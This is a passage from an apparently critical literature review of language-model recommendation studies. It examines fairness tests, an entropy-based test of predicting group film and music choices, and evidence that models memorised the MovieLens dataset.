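
If the benefit is the share of correct films, Nina's Δ*B* is +0.2, Mark's is −0.2, and δ is −0.4. If the benefit is whether the list has any correct film, both changes are zero. Deldjoo and Nazary use the second kind of measure, a hit measure, and also propose one for ranking quality, so a tester has to choose the measure carefully.

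They define three comparisons:

- **Neutral against the true label.** Does stating the user's real group change the benefit?
- **Neutral against an assigned label.** What happens if the prompt describes every user as male, or every user as female?
- **Neutral lists across groups.** Do men and women benefit equally when the prompt mentions no group? This is the group gap with neutral prompts.

The last comparison is needed because δ doesn't account for the groups' starting hit rates. Suppose the neutral hit rate is 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women, and a label raises the women's rate to 0.5 while the men's stays the same. The label has removed the gap, yet δ is −0.2, which looks like unfairness to men. Deldjoo and Nazary define the neutral comparison but leave its results to future work.

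Their experiment used 80 MovieLens users. They trained on the first 80 percent of each person's ratings and tested on the rest, with zero, one or two examples in the prompt. None of the six gender differences they report was statistically significant, and one of the six age differences was (δ = 0.055, p = 0.022). They conclude that significance tests confirm the age differences are not random.

That claim is too strong, because if none of the 12 effects were real and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 46 percent of the time. The fractions in the results also imply that the age comparison had 73 older users and only seven younger ones. Deldjoo and Nazary write that the system favoured older users, but by their definitions it favoured younger ones, because the older group's benefit fell while the younger group's did not change.

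The framework is more useful than this first test of it. It separates helpful changes from harmful ones, which neither similarity to the neutral list nor true preference alignment can do.

### A review of whether fairness tests consider personalisation

In *Unveiling Bias in Fairness Evaluations of Large Language Models*, Sah, Lian and Islam (2024) review the literature and conclude that most fairness tests for film and music recommendation do not account for personalisation. They argue that equal results for large groups can hide bias against smaller groups or individuals, and recommend testing how recommendations change when one fact about the user changes.

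The criticism fits FaiRLLM, but the review is weak evidence about the whole field. It doesn't describe how the researchers searched for papers or how many papers "most" refers to. Its 30 references include two papers listed twice, and many are about chatbots' personalities or language models in general. The review also preceded CFaiRLLM.

Sah and colleagues propose using personality to make recommendations fairer and more personal. They acknowledge that the methods for inferring personality may be biased.

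### PerFairX and its ten profiles

Sah (2025) tried this in *PerFairX* with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, using five user profiles from MovieLens-10M and five from Last.fm-360K. The profiles describe the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sah inferred these traits from the users' behaviour rather than from personality tests, for example linking science fiction to openness and romance to agreeableness.

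The neutral prompt is a request for 15 popular titles "suitable for a general audience". An example of the personality prompt begins "I am an introverted movie lover who prefers thoughtful, emotional stories". The second prompt adds a personality trait, but it also adds a direct statement of taste and omits the request for popular titles, and any of these differences could change the list.

Sah reports that personality prompts make recommendations fit users better but widen the gap between demographic groups. For DeepSeek on films, the personality alignment score rose from 0.280 to 0.848, while the demographic gap in recommendations rose from 0.237 to 0.726. ChatGPT's alignment score fell slightly, from 0.749 to 0.739, and its demographic gap still widened.

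The alignment score compares the inferred personality with the genres of the recommended titles. Since that personality is inferred partly from genres, a high score may only mean that the model recommended familiar genres. Precision, the share of recommendations that were correct, would be a better test. With personality prompts, precision on films was 0.050 for ChatGPT and 0.150 for DeepSeek. But Sah gives no precision for the neutral prompts, so we can't tell whether mentioning personality helped.

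The demographic results have more basic problems:

- The neutral prompt is the same for everyone, so differences between groups should come only from random variation in the model's answers. Yet ChatGPT's reported gap on films is 0.679 out of a possible 1.
- Another fairness score, equal opportunity, is the difference between groups in the share of relevant titles that the model recommends. ChatGPT's average for that share, called recall, is 0.015 on films. With five users, no group's average can then exceed 0.075, but the reported gap between groups is 0.952.
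- MovieLens-10M doesn't include users' gender, age or occupation, and Sah does not explain where these came from.

The written discussion also describes ChatGPT as slightly fairer on these measures, but the results table shows smaller gaps for DeepSeek on both films and music. The reported trade-off is therefore unreliable evidence, regardless of the sample size.

Five profiles per domain would be too few to measure group gaps even if the calculations were sound. A sample that small can show that an effect is possible, such as a model replacing most of a list after a change of prompt, and can expose faults in a procedure before a larger test. It can't establish how common an effect is. If an effect appeared for all five of five randomly chosen users, the 95 percent lower bound on its frequency in the wider population would still be only about 55 percent. Even that bound requires random selection,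 and Sah chose these profiles as representative instead.

Comparing groups is even harder, because five people split at best into groups of three and two. A researcher would need about 370 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 35 and 45 percent.

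## An entropy test of predictions for large and small groups

Saha and Choudhury tested how well models predict a group's choices as the group gets smaller, in some cases to as few as three people. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 5,000 prompts for films and as many for music. For each prompt, the models had to choose ten titles from 50 candidates and rank them. The researchers scored each list by how well it fits the choices of the whole group, rather than by counting hits.

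### The case for testing models on people's behaviour

Saha and Choudhury were more interested in generalisation than in recommendations. Generalisation is a model's ability to do well on material it did not see in training. Most tests of generalisation use questions with one right answer, such as maths problems. But developers train models on so much of the public internet that the training data may include these questions, so a high score may reflect only memorisation. New questions are expensive to write and may also end up in training data.

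They propose testing models on predictions of human behaviour instead. They argue that almost all online text records what some person did in some situation, so a model that learns to predict the next word is in effect learning to predict people. They also draw on Alan Turing, who thought a machine could play passable chess but found passing for a human the more interesting challenge. A maths problem has the same answer whoever solves it, but to answer as a particular person would, a model must also know something about that person. They therefore consider imitating specific people the strongest test of generalisation.

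The worry about memory is reasonable, and the proposal is cheap because it reuses existing data and the GPT runs cost about $192 in total. But a harder task is not always a better test. People are hard to predict partly because of chance, such as what a friend happened to suggest that evening, and a model can't predict chance by generalising better. The researchers also argue that a model can't pass by memory because tastes change, but this argument is weak because the data is a fixed file that has been public since 2003.

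They sort tasks into three cases by what the right answer depends on, and assign each of their three prompt setups to a case:

| Case | The answer depends on | Example | Prompt setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | the situation only | maths and general knowledge | label only |
| Average | the situation and the person's group | questions about a culture's norms | label and history |
| Strongest | the individual, even within a group | recommending items to one person | history only |

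The definitions make sense, but the prompt setups do not fit them. The paper treats a prompt that gives only the label "25-34 year old male clerk" as the weakest case, in which the answer should not depend on the group. But the score for that prompt depends entirely on what male clerks of that age watched. That makes it an average case, which is how the hypothesis section describes prediction from group attributes alone. Adding a label to a history also turns the strongest case into an average one, which is odd because the label narrows the group further.

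The confusion arises because the cases describe tasks and the setups describe prompts. Whether film choice depends on the individual is a fact about people, so leaving someone's age out of a prompt does not change it. None of the setups tests the strongest case anyway, because the score always uses a group's choices, never one person's.

The researchers also drew histories and candidates separately for each setup, so the prompts are not paired. Adding a label changes both the wording and the group that the model has to predict. If prompts with a label score better, the label may have helped, or the labelled groups may have been easier to predict.

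### Entropy and cross-entropy

Suppose someone picks one viewing at random from a group's records, and a friend has to guess the film. Entropy measures how uncertain the friend is. If everyone watched the same film, the entropy is zero. If four films are equally likely, it is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the film. Fifty equally likely films give 5.64 bits, the highest possible value for 50 films.

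Saha and Choudhury define the target entropy of a group as:

target entropy = −Σ *p*(*b* | *δ*) log *p*(*b* | *δ*)

Here *b* is a candidate item, *δ* is the group, and *p*(*b* | *δ*) is the item's share of the group's choices. The sum runs over all candidates, and base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits. An item that nobody in the group chose adds zero to the sum.

Cross-entropy scores a predicted distribution against the real one. It has the same form, but the probability inside the logarithm comes from the model, *θ*:

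cross-entropy = −Σ *p*(*b* | *δ*) log *p*(*b* | *δ*, *θ*)

Cross-entropy sums a penalty for each item, which is larger the less probability the model gave that item, weighted by how often the group chose it. If a group splits evenly between two films, the target entropy is 1 bit. A prediction of 50–50 also scores 1 bit, while a prediction of 90–10 scores 1.74. Cross-entropy equals the target entropy when the prediction is exactly right and is higher otherwise. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper defines better generalisation as a smaller average divergence across groups.

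The researchers plot cross-entropy against target entropy, so perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. They expected real models' scores to stay near the diagonal at high target entropy, then level off or rise as target entropy falls. They call the point where the curve turns the "inflection point", although it is strictly a minimum. A turn at a lower target entropy is supposed to be better, because the model can predict more concentrated tastes before it starts to fail. To draw the curve, they average the scores within 200 bands of target entropy, smooth the averages over 30 bands at a time, and fit a fourth-degree polynomial.

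### Building the group and its 50 candidates

The program builds each test as follows:

1. Draw 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 items at random from the catalogue. These become the history in the prompt.
2. Find the users who match the label, if there is one, and who have at least 60 percent of the history items. With no history, take everyone who matches the label.
3. Stop if a history leaves fewer than three users.
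4. Draw 25 items that nobody in this group has chosen.
5. Fill the list up to 50 with random items that at least one member has chosen, leaving out the history.
6. Shuffle the candidates and record how often the group chose each one. These frequencies are the target.

Step 5 normally adds 25 items. It adds more only for very broad groups, such as all users, who together may have chosen nearly every item. An item counts as chosen if a user rated or played it, apparently regardless of the rating, so the film test is more about predicting what people watch than what they like.

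Taken literally, the pseudocode that Saha and Choudhury published for the test skips to the next history length whenever a group is large enough, so it would never produce candidates for a prompt with a history. They presumably meant the program to continue to step 4 in that case.

The paper's sample prompt describes the user as a male clerical worker aged 25 to 34 who has watched *Out of Sight*, *The Horse Whisperer*, *The Empire Strikes Back*, *The Odd Couple II* and *Marathon Man*. The algorithm picks these five films at random, and possibly nobody in the data has seen all of them, although the prompt reads like one man's viewing record. The target comes from all the male clerical workers of that age who have seen at least three of the five.

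The switch from one user to a group is a smaller limitation than the random history. If the user could be any member of the group, the best ranking puts the films that most members chose at the top, and the score rewards that ranking. But a real person's last five films might include four horror films, which is a strong clue to the next one. Five random films seldom show such a pattern, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model uses a real record.

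The three-user rule also favours heavy viewers and widely seen films. The average MovieLens user has rated 166 of 3,706 films. If people watched films at random, the chance that such a user had seen at least six of ten randomly drawn films would be less than two in a million. For a user who had rated 1,000 films, it would be about three in a hundred. Popular films make matches likelier than this, but long histories still rarely match three users. For each type of label, and for no label, the film test has 300 prompts at history lengths of one, three and five, between 43 and 147 at ten, and at most five at 20. It has only 77 prompts with a label and no history, because each group needs just one.

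Saha and Choudhury take a low target entropy to mean that a group has few members, but the way they build the target makes this doubtful. In a group of three, if each person counts once per film, every chosen film has one, two or three viewers. With 25 films, the entropy cannot fall below 4.43 bits, which is close to the maximum of 4.64. The entropy for a large group can be much lower. If one film has 3,000 viewers and the other 24 have 30 each, it is only 1.60 bits.

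So the smallest film groups should have high target entropies, and the lowest values should come from larger groups in which one or two films are far more popular than the rest. Music may be different if the frequencies count plays, because one listener can play a song hundreds of times. The researchers do not specify whether they counted plays or listeners.

"How Stated and Implied Demographics Change Language Models' Predictions of Movie and Music Taste" defines a group attribute as meaningful if it lowers entropy more than a random group of similar size would, but it does not report results for random groups. Running the same procedure on random groups would show how much of the change in entropy comes from shared taste and how much from group size alone.

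### Turning a ranked list into probabilities

Computing cross-entropy requires a probability for each of the 50 candidates, but the model only lists ten titles in order. Saha and Choudhury therefore use the true probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest. They assign the top ten to the model's titles, in the model's order, and the rest to the 40 unlisted titles, starting with those the group actually chose most often. This puts the unlisted titles in the best possible order, so the researchers rightly call the estimate optimistic.

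Here is a small version with five candidates, in which the model lists D first and A second:

| Item | True probability | Probability assigned to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The target entropy is 2.01 bits and the cross-entropy is 2.36, so the model's mistake adds 0.35 bits. Listing A and then B would have scored 2.01, the best possible score, even if the model had no information about the other three. Listing B and then A would have scored 2.05. The worst possible list, E and then D, scores 2.98.

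The method gives the predicted distribution the same numbers as the true one in a different order, so the two always have the same entropy. If a group has one overwhelming favourite, the prediction will have one too, though perhaps the wrong film. The model therefore can't be overconfident or underconfident. The paper defines generalisation as the capacity to follow changes in entropy as the context changes, but this score doesn't test whether the model can predict the entropy at all.

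The order also stops mattering when tastes are so evenly spread that all candidates are equally likely. Each candidate then gets the same probability wherever the model ranks it, so every ranking scores perfectly. Small differences in popularity hardly change this. If the five true probabilities were 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, the penalty for the worst list would be about 0.01 bits, compared with 0.97 in the example above.

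So the scoring method produces some of the closeness to the diagonal at high target entropy that the researchers expected for broad groups. Their random baseline, which picks ten of the 50 candidates by chance, helps guard against misreading this because random lists get the same advantage. A model's curve is informative only where it is clearly below the random one.

### Infinite scores

A more serious problem is that the cross-entropy can be infinite, because half of the candidates normally have a true probability of zero. Suppose the true probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and nobody chose D or E. If the model lists A and then D, A gets 0.5, D gets 0.3 and B gets 0.2, which leaves zero for C. Since people did choose C, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the cross-entropy is infinite.

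The score is also infinite whenever a list includes an item the group never chose, because some chosen item is then left out. Ten random picks avoid all 25 never-chosen items only about once in 3,100 attempts, so nearly every score for the random baseline should be infinite. One infinite score would also make the average for its band infinite, along with every smoothed average that includes that band.

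Saha and Choudhury nevertheless plot finite curves for the random baseline. They must have adjusted the zeros or left out the affected prompts, but they describe neither.

One standard adjustment comes from research on calibrated recommendations, which aim to match the mix of genres in a user's past choices. As Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, explain, researchers often blend a little of the target distribution into the predicted one:

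adjusted probability = (1 − *α*) × predicted probability + *α* × target probability

A common value for *α* is 0.01. In the example with A and D, the target entropy is 1.49 bits, and the score depends heavily on *α*:

| *α* | Cross-entropy, bits |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.99 |
| 0.001 | 3.65 |
| 0.000001 | 5.65 |
| 0 | infinite |

The model's list is the same in every row. If the researchers used an adjustment like this one, its size would affect the height of every curve and could affect where the curves turn. The numbers on the graphs are therefore hard to interpret without the code. Comparisons between models are safer if all the lists went through the same adjustment, but the size of the differences would still depend on that adjustment.

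Smoothing also limits the advantage of evenly spread tastes. The order of the chosen items still doesn't matter, but each item on the list that was never chosen adds a penalty.

A bounded measure would avoid infinite scores. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of Kullback–Leibler divergence that stays finite even if the prediction gives some items zero probability.

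### What popularity alone could achieve

Much of the task is telling chosen items from never-chosen ones, and an item's fame is a good indicator of which is which. The candidates in the sample prompt include blockbusters such as *The Matrix*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Independence Day* alongside lesser-known films such as *The Sticky Fingers of Time* and *Freedom for Us*. A model could do well by listing the blockbusters every time and ignoring the label and the history.

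*Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) warns about this kind of test, in which easily spotted wrong answers make a recommender look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a system ranks someone's next film 100th out of 3,700. In real use, that film would not appear in a list of ten. But if the system ranks it against 49 films drawn at random, only one or two of them would be expected to rank higher, and the film would almost certainly make the top ten.

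Some evidence favours small candidate sets. *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) found that testing against the full catalogue made every algorithm look significantly less effective than it was, and that sampled sets gave better estimates. This is probably because a full catalogue contains many items the user would have liked but never came across, and the test counts recommending them as mistakes.

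The more important omission is a popularity baseline. Saha and Choudhury compare the models only with random lists, which are very easy to beat. Ranking the same 50 films by how many MovieLens users have rated each one would show how well a list can score without any information about the group.

### Asking the model for its own probabilities

An experimenter could get the probabilities from the model instead of borrowing the true ones. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of doing this: reading off the probability the model assigned to each answer option, having it write out 30 simulated answers in a row, and asking it to state the percentages. Besides opinion surveys, they used 346 people's ratings of how likely they were to read various well-known books. Predicting these ratings is fairly close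 to predicting taste in films.

Stated percentages worked best. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.229 on average, so about 23 percent of the probability would have to move to match the real distribution. Giving every answer the same percentage was off by 0.363, and GPT-4's raw answer probabilities were off by 0.550. The raw probabilities didn't match the odds of a coin even when the prompt stated them.

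Answer probabilities did better in later work. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), those from smaller Llama models gave the closest match in 10 of 24 settings, after a correction based on human data.

Stating percentages for 50 films is probably harder than for four survey answers, but it would test whether a model can predict which groups agree on a few favourites and which are divided.

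In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) had models produce the spread of answers themselves. Six models answered questions from four German and American surveys as one respondent at a time, and the researchers compared the combined answers with the real ones. When the prompts described each respondent, the models did better on questions where real answers varied more, but without descriptions they did better on questions where people mostly agreed.

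The result with descriptions resembles the pattern Saha and Choudhury expected, in which predictions are better at high entropy. But here the spread in answers did not come from the scoring, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would have done badly on the questions that divided people.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a score called "equivalent sample size", which is easier to interpret than bits. It is the amount of real data that an ordinary machine-learning model would need to predict as accurately as the language model. Applied to films, it could show that GPT-4o's list for male clerks is as good as a forecast based on the records of, say, 20 male clerks. Gao, Han and Liang tested the score on American household economic data, where the language models' equivalent sample size was large for some variables and much smaller for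 others.

### Predicting a group and predicting a person

The test was originally meant to show whether a model can predict one person's choices, and a close fit to a group's choices would not show that. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured the difference between group and individual prediction in survey research. It split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Across four datasets, the models' predictions explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the variation in those deviations. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

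More information about the person helped a little. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10 percent of the variation with an empty description, 2.19 percent with demographics, and 4.44 percent with each person's full earlier survey records. Chance does not explain most of the shortfall, because in a dataset where the same people answered the same questions twice, about 61 percent of the variation in deviations was stable.

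Ahn and colleagues' method for survey answers would also work for film choices. An experimenter could use each film's overall popularity as the starting prediction and test whether the label or the history helps the model predict whose choices differ from it.

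## What the entropy test found in movies and music

In Saha and Choudhury's test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini predicted groups' choices better than random lists did, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did only slightly better than random. All three did worse with music than with films. The researchers plot the results as curves and give no confidence intervals or exact values for the main comparisons, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the differences.

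Some of the curves also rest on far fewer prompts than others:

| What the prompt includes | Film prompts | Music prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Label and history | 4,024 | about 3,900 |
| History only | 994 | 992 |
| Label only | 77 | about 31 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The label-only result for women's film choices comes from a single list of 50 candidates. Few prompts in either the film or the music test include a 20-item history. The music test has six to 13 such prompts for each type of label and for no label, and the film test has none that combine a 20-item history with all three labels.

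### The curves and their turning points

Saha and Choudhury compare the models mainly by their "inflection points", the target entropies at which the smoothed curves stop falling and start to rise. They report four main findings:

1. **The GPT models beat Llama.** For films, both GPT curves are close to the diagonal. GPT-4o is slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini, and Llama is close to random.
2. **Music is harder than films.** The curves for music turn at much higher target entropies and are further from the diagonal.
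3. **A label helps when added to a history.** With both in the prompt, the curves turn at a lower target entropy than with the history alone, for films and for music.
4. **More detail raises cross-entropy.** The scores get worse when the prompt combines several labels, and also when it has a longer history.

The smoothing makes the exact turning points uncertain. Each smoothed value averages 30 of the 200 bands, or 15 percent of the range, so it mixes groups with quite different target entropies. If the smoothing averaged each band with the 29 before it, rather than with neighbours on both sides, it would also shift the whole curve sideways by about 7 percent of the range.

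The fitted fourth-degree polynomial always has at least one turning point, even if the real relationship has none. That point may be outside the range of the data, but noise can easily move it inside, especially near the ends of the curve, where there may be few prompts.

The label-only curve for music is particularly doubtful. Its 31 or so prompts can fill at most 31 bands, so there are only two complete runs of 30 to average. A fourth-degree polynomial has five coefficients, so fitting one requires at least five points. The researchers must have averaged incomplete runs or filled in the empty bands, but they don't mention doing either.

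### Why the random baseline matters more than the diagonal

The distance from the diagonal is a poor measure of skill because the scoring method favours groups with evenly spread choices. In the following example, a model lists two of five candidate films. The random score is the average over all 20 possible lists. The "half-right" model gives the best possible list on half the prompts and a random one on the rest, so it is equally skilled in every row.

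| Real shares of the five films, percent | Target entropy | Random | Half-right model | Distance from diagonal, half-right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 21, 20, 19, 18 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0.0 |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 2.01 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 0.2 |
| 80, 10, 5, 3, 2 | 1.07 | 3.40 | 2.24 | 1.2 |

Judged by the diagonal, the half-right model seems almost perfect for the first group and poor for the third. A model that gave the best list a quarter of the time would score 2.32, 2.36 and 2.82. Its curve would rise as target entropy fell, and Saha and Choudhury would take this to mean that it had stopped generalising, although its skill had not changed.

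A fairer measure is how much of the gap between random and perfect predictions the model closes at the same target entropy:

share of gap closed = (random score − model's score) / (random score − target entropy)

The half-right model closes half the gap in every row, but the gap in the first row is only about 0.005 bits. This means we can't use groups with such evenly spread choices to tell a good model from a bad one.

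Saha and Choudhury write that the label-only film curves almost follow the diagonal and conclude that models can generalise from broad groups. But this supports their conclusion only to the extent that random lists follow the diagonal less closely on the same 77 prompts.

The GPT models' advantage over Llama is the best-supported result. All the models answered the same prompts and the researchers scored them the same way, so differences between the groups can't explain it. On the same prompts, a lower turning point suggests more skill, because a better model's curve rises only where the random curve rises more steeply.

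Some of Llama's shortfall could come from failing to follow instructions. The prompt required a Python list of titles in double quotes, with no other text, and a small model may sometimes break such rules or recommend titles that are not among the candidates. The researchers do not report how often this happened or how they scored it. The GPT models may also have done better largely because they recognised famous titles, and the study has no popularity baseline to rule this out.

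### Adding labels or history changes the group

The third and fourth findings seem to conflict. A label lowers the turning point when added to a history, yet combining more labels raises cross-entropy. But a turning point describes the shape of a curve, while an average also depends on which groups the prompts ask about. Here is an invented example:

| Prompt | Score at a target entropy of 3.5 | Score at a target entropy of 4.5 | Share of prompts at 4.5 | Average score |
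|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 4.2 | 4.8 | 20% | 4.32 |
| Label and history | 4.1 | 4.6 | 80% | 4.50 |

The labelled prompts score better at both target entropies but worse on average, because more of them are about groups whose choices are widely spread. Perfect predictions would average 4.3 bits for the labelled prompts and 3.7 for the others.

Something like this may have happened with films, since the way the test builds its groups should give the smallest groups high target entropies. It can't explain the music result, because Saha and Choudhury report that combining gender and continent lowered the target entropy for music, but the models' cross-entropy still rose.

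Another possible explanation for both is that the model just picks famous titles, which would lead to more mistakes as the group shrinks. Half the candidates are normally items that nobody in the group has chosen. If the group is all the women in the film data, these are films that none of the more than a thousand women rated, so most will be obscure. A group of three, by contrast, may not have rated some well-known films, so those can be included.

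Longer histories also shrink the group. A one-film history matches everyone who rated that film, about 270 people for the average film in MovieLens-1M. A ten-film history matches only people who rated at least six of the ten, possibly just three people. Adding films therefore changes both whose choices the model has to predict and how much information it has about them.

Saha and Choudhury instead blame the models' difficulty in using context. That is plausible. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on records of app use and also found that more context did not guarantee better personalisation. But the entropy test can't separate this difficulty from the change in groups. An experimenter could do so by keeping the group and its 50 candidates fixed and varying only how much of the label and history the prompt includes.

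The random lists offer a partial check on the existing data. If their scores worsen as much as the models' scores when labels or history items are added, the most likely cause is that the groups became harder to predict. The researchers plot this breakdown for random lists but do not discuss it.

The longest histories have too few prompts to support a trend. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the average of 300 prompts has a standard error of 0.03 bits, compared with 0.22 for five prompts and 0.35 for two. Even the larger samples are less informative than their size suggests, because the same heavy viewers probably belong to many of the groups.

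Resampling users instead of prompts would account for this overlap. *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?* (Chen and Li, 2026) resamples users 10,000 times to get a 95 percent interval for each comparison. The entropy test would also require rebuilding the groups and their targets for each resample.

### What the curves imply about small groups and individuals

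Saha and Choudhury take the rise in cross-entropy at low target entropies as evidence that models can't tailor predictions to smaller groups. But if the lowest target entropies for films come from larger groups with one or two dominant films, the rise would mean that the models failed to pick out those films. Plotting the share of the gap closed against group size would test their claim directly.

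The researchers also conclude that the models will not be good at modelling individuals. They may well be right, but a group score is weak evidence for this. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) finds that rewording a prompt can make simulated answers match individuals better while making the overall spread of answers less realistic. A model's success or failure with groups is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it does with individuals.

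### Is music really harder to predict?

Saha and Choudhury describe music as "inherently more difficult" to predict than films. One reason they give is that the music data contain more interactions, because people listen to music more often than they watch films. The set of roughly 1,000 listeners averages about 19,300 plays per person, according to Music Technology Group's figures, compared with 166 ratings per person in MovieLens-1M.

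Variety is a more convincing reason than the number of records for music being harder to predict. The music data include about 177,000 artists, compared with 3,706 rated films, and a model probably has little information about many of those artists. More records should not in themselves make prediction harder, because they give a more precise picture of what each group likes.

But the test can't have drawn its histories evenly from all that music. Even someone who had played 5,000 of the artists would have only about a one in ten million chance of knowing at least six of ten random ones from their own listening. The chance would be even lower for individual songs. Yet the test has 240 music prompts with a ten-item history and no label, compared with 89 for films. The researchers almost certainly used a shorter list of more popular items, but they don't describe one, so it's hard to know how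 obscure the music was.

They also suggest that the labels did not suit music. The music labels cover gender, country and continent but not age, which the dataset records for some listeners. Rampisela and colleagues included age in their music experiment. Better labels might improve some predictions, but unsuitable labels can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did worse on music when the prompt gave only a history.

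The researchers do not specify how they counted choices, and the counting method might matter more. Suppose a group of three has played 25 of the candidate songs, with one listener for each song. If each listener counts once per song, the target entropy is 4.64 bits. If every play counts, and one person played a favourite 300 times while the group played the other 24 songs once each, the entropy is only 0.72 bits, and the model would mainly have to guess that person's favourite.

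Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether music taste is harder to predict than movie taste. Chen and Li tested six small open models on a larger MovieLens set and on the same Last.fm data, with artists instead of songs. The models received up to eight of a person's recent choices and ranked eight new candidates, one of which the person later chose. The candidates were similarly popular, so picking the most famous one would not help much.

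The score is NDCG@5, which counts only the top five places. Random ordering would average about 0.37. The language models averaged 0.514 for films and 0.451 for music. A conventional recommender that learned from other users' choices scored 0.698 and 0.538 on the same candidates. Music was harder for both kinds of system, so at least part of the gap between films and music probably comes from the data, not from a lack of musical knowledge in language models.

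Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, found the opposite with older models. They gave ChatGPT-4 the histories of users, without demographic labels, and scored its top ten recommendations with NDCG. ChatGPT-4 came much closer to the best conventional system on music, where it scored 0.283 to that system's 0.315, than on films, where it scored 0.182 to 0.283. Random recommendations scored below 0.01 on both.

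Their music data had just 1,507 items because they kept only users and items with at least ten interactions. That probably made the task easier, and it suggests that how hard music is to predict depends a good deal on which music is in the test. Saha and Choudhury's models may also have had an advantage on films if MovieLens was in their training data.

### The warning about stereotypes

Saha and Choudhury warn against treating their results as evidence that people in the same demographic group behave alike. They assume only that behaviour follows some probability distribution and that hidden variables influence it. Age, gender and country stand in for those variables in the experiment, but the method would work with any other grouping, such as dog lovers.

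The warning is justified because the test rewards stereotyping. If a label describes young male clerks, the best list contains the films that most of them have seen, and a model gets a perfect score by recommending those films to every young male clerk. The study also has no results for random groups, so it can't show how much the members' tastes have in common.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), a more recent experiment on personal values, illustrates the risk. It reports that demographic profiles made five of seven models' answers more accurate on average, but only by pushing them towards a typical answer for each group. The answers of GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, tended to differ more between age groups that were further apart. A model can therefore become more accurate about a group while losing the differences between its members, which a group score doesn't measure.

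### No repeat on newer models

No known study has repeated the entropy test on models released in 2026. The three models tested date from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the results don't show how well today's models predict film or music choices.

The closest recent evidence comes from opinion surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 could predict how groups' answers differ from the national result. Across 382 differences too large to be sampling noise, the models got the direction right 79 to 83 percent of the time. A prediction that stayed at the national figure counted as half right. A statistical model based on demographics scored 77 percent.

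These newer models can predict some differences between groups. But predicting whether a group is above or below a national figure is much easier than choosing and ranking ten films out of 50, so the survey results don't show how well the models would do on Saha and Choudhury's test.

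## Whether models had already seen the MovieLens data

Saha and Choudhury argue that models can't rely on memorisation because tastes change. That would hold for a live service, where the tester asks what someone will watch next week, but not for a fixed file like MovieLens-1M. The ratings and the users' demographics come in the same download, so a model trained on a copy could have seen the questions, the answers and the demographic labels.

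### What nine models recovered

In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine GPT and Llama models had memorized MovieLens-1M. They tested each of the dataset's three files separately. For the film file, the model was given an ID number and had to supply the exact title. For the user file, it was given an ID number and had to supply the person's exact gender, age, occupation and zip code. For the interaction file, it had to name the next film in a particular user's record.

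They then tested the same models as recommenders. They gave each model 80 percent of a user's films and counted a hit if any of the remaining films appeared among its first ten recommendations.

| Model | Films recovered | Users recovered | Interactions recovered | HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 0.690 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 60.5% | 17.4% | 8.9% | 0.590 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 15.1% | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.512 |
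| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 0.309 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8.0% | 15.8% | 6.8% | 0.515 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7.7% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.592 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.7% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 0.350 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.7% | 13.3% | 6.2% | 0.298 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.9% | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.142 |

The film results are convincing because ID numbers are arbitrary. General knowledge of cinema doesn't help, so GPT-4o must have learned the pairs from some copy of the catalogue. It recovered not only 89 percent of the most popular fifth of films but also 64 percent of the least popular fifth.

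The interaction results are also too high to be explained by simple luck. Each user rates a film only once, so a model that named the same film every time would be right for at most 0.6 percent of the million ratings. Some correct answers could still be good guesses, for example if people tend to rate similar films one after another.

The user results are hard to explain. Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, apparently gave the exact details of about 660 users, including their zip codes, even though it recalled only 2 percent of the film titles.

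### Does memory explain the accuracy?

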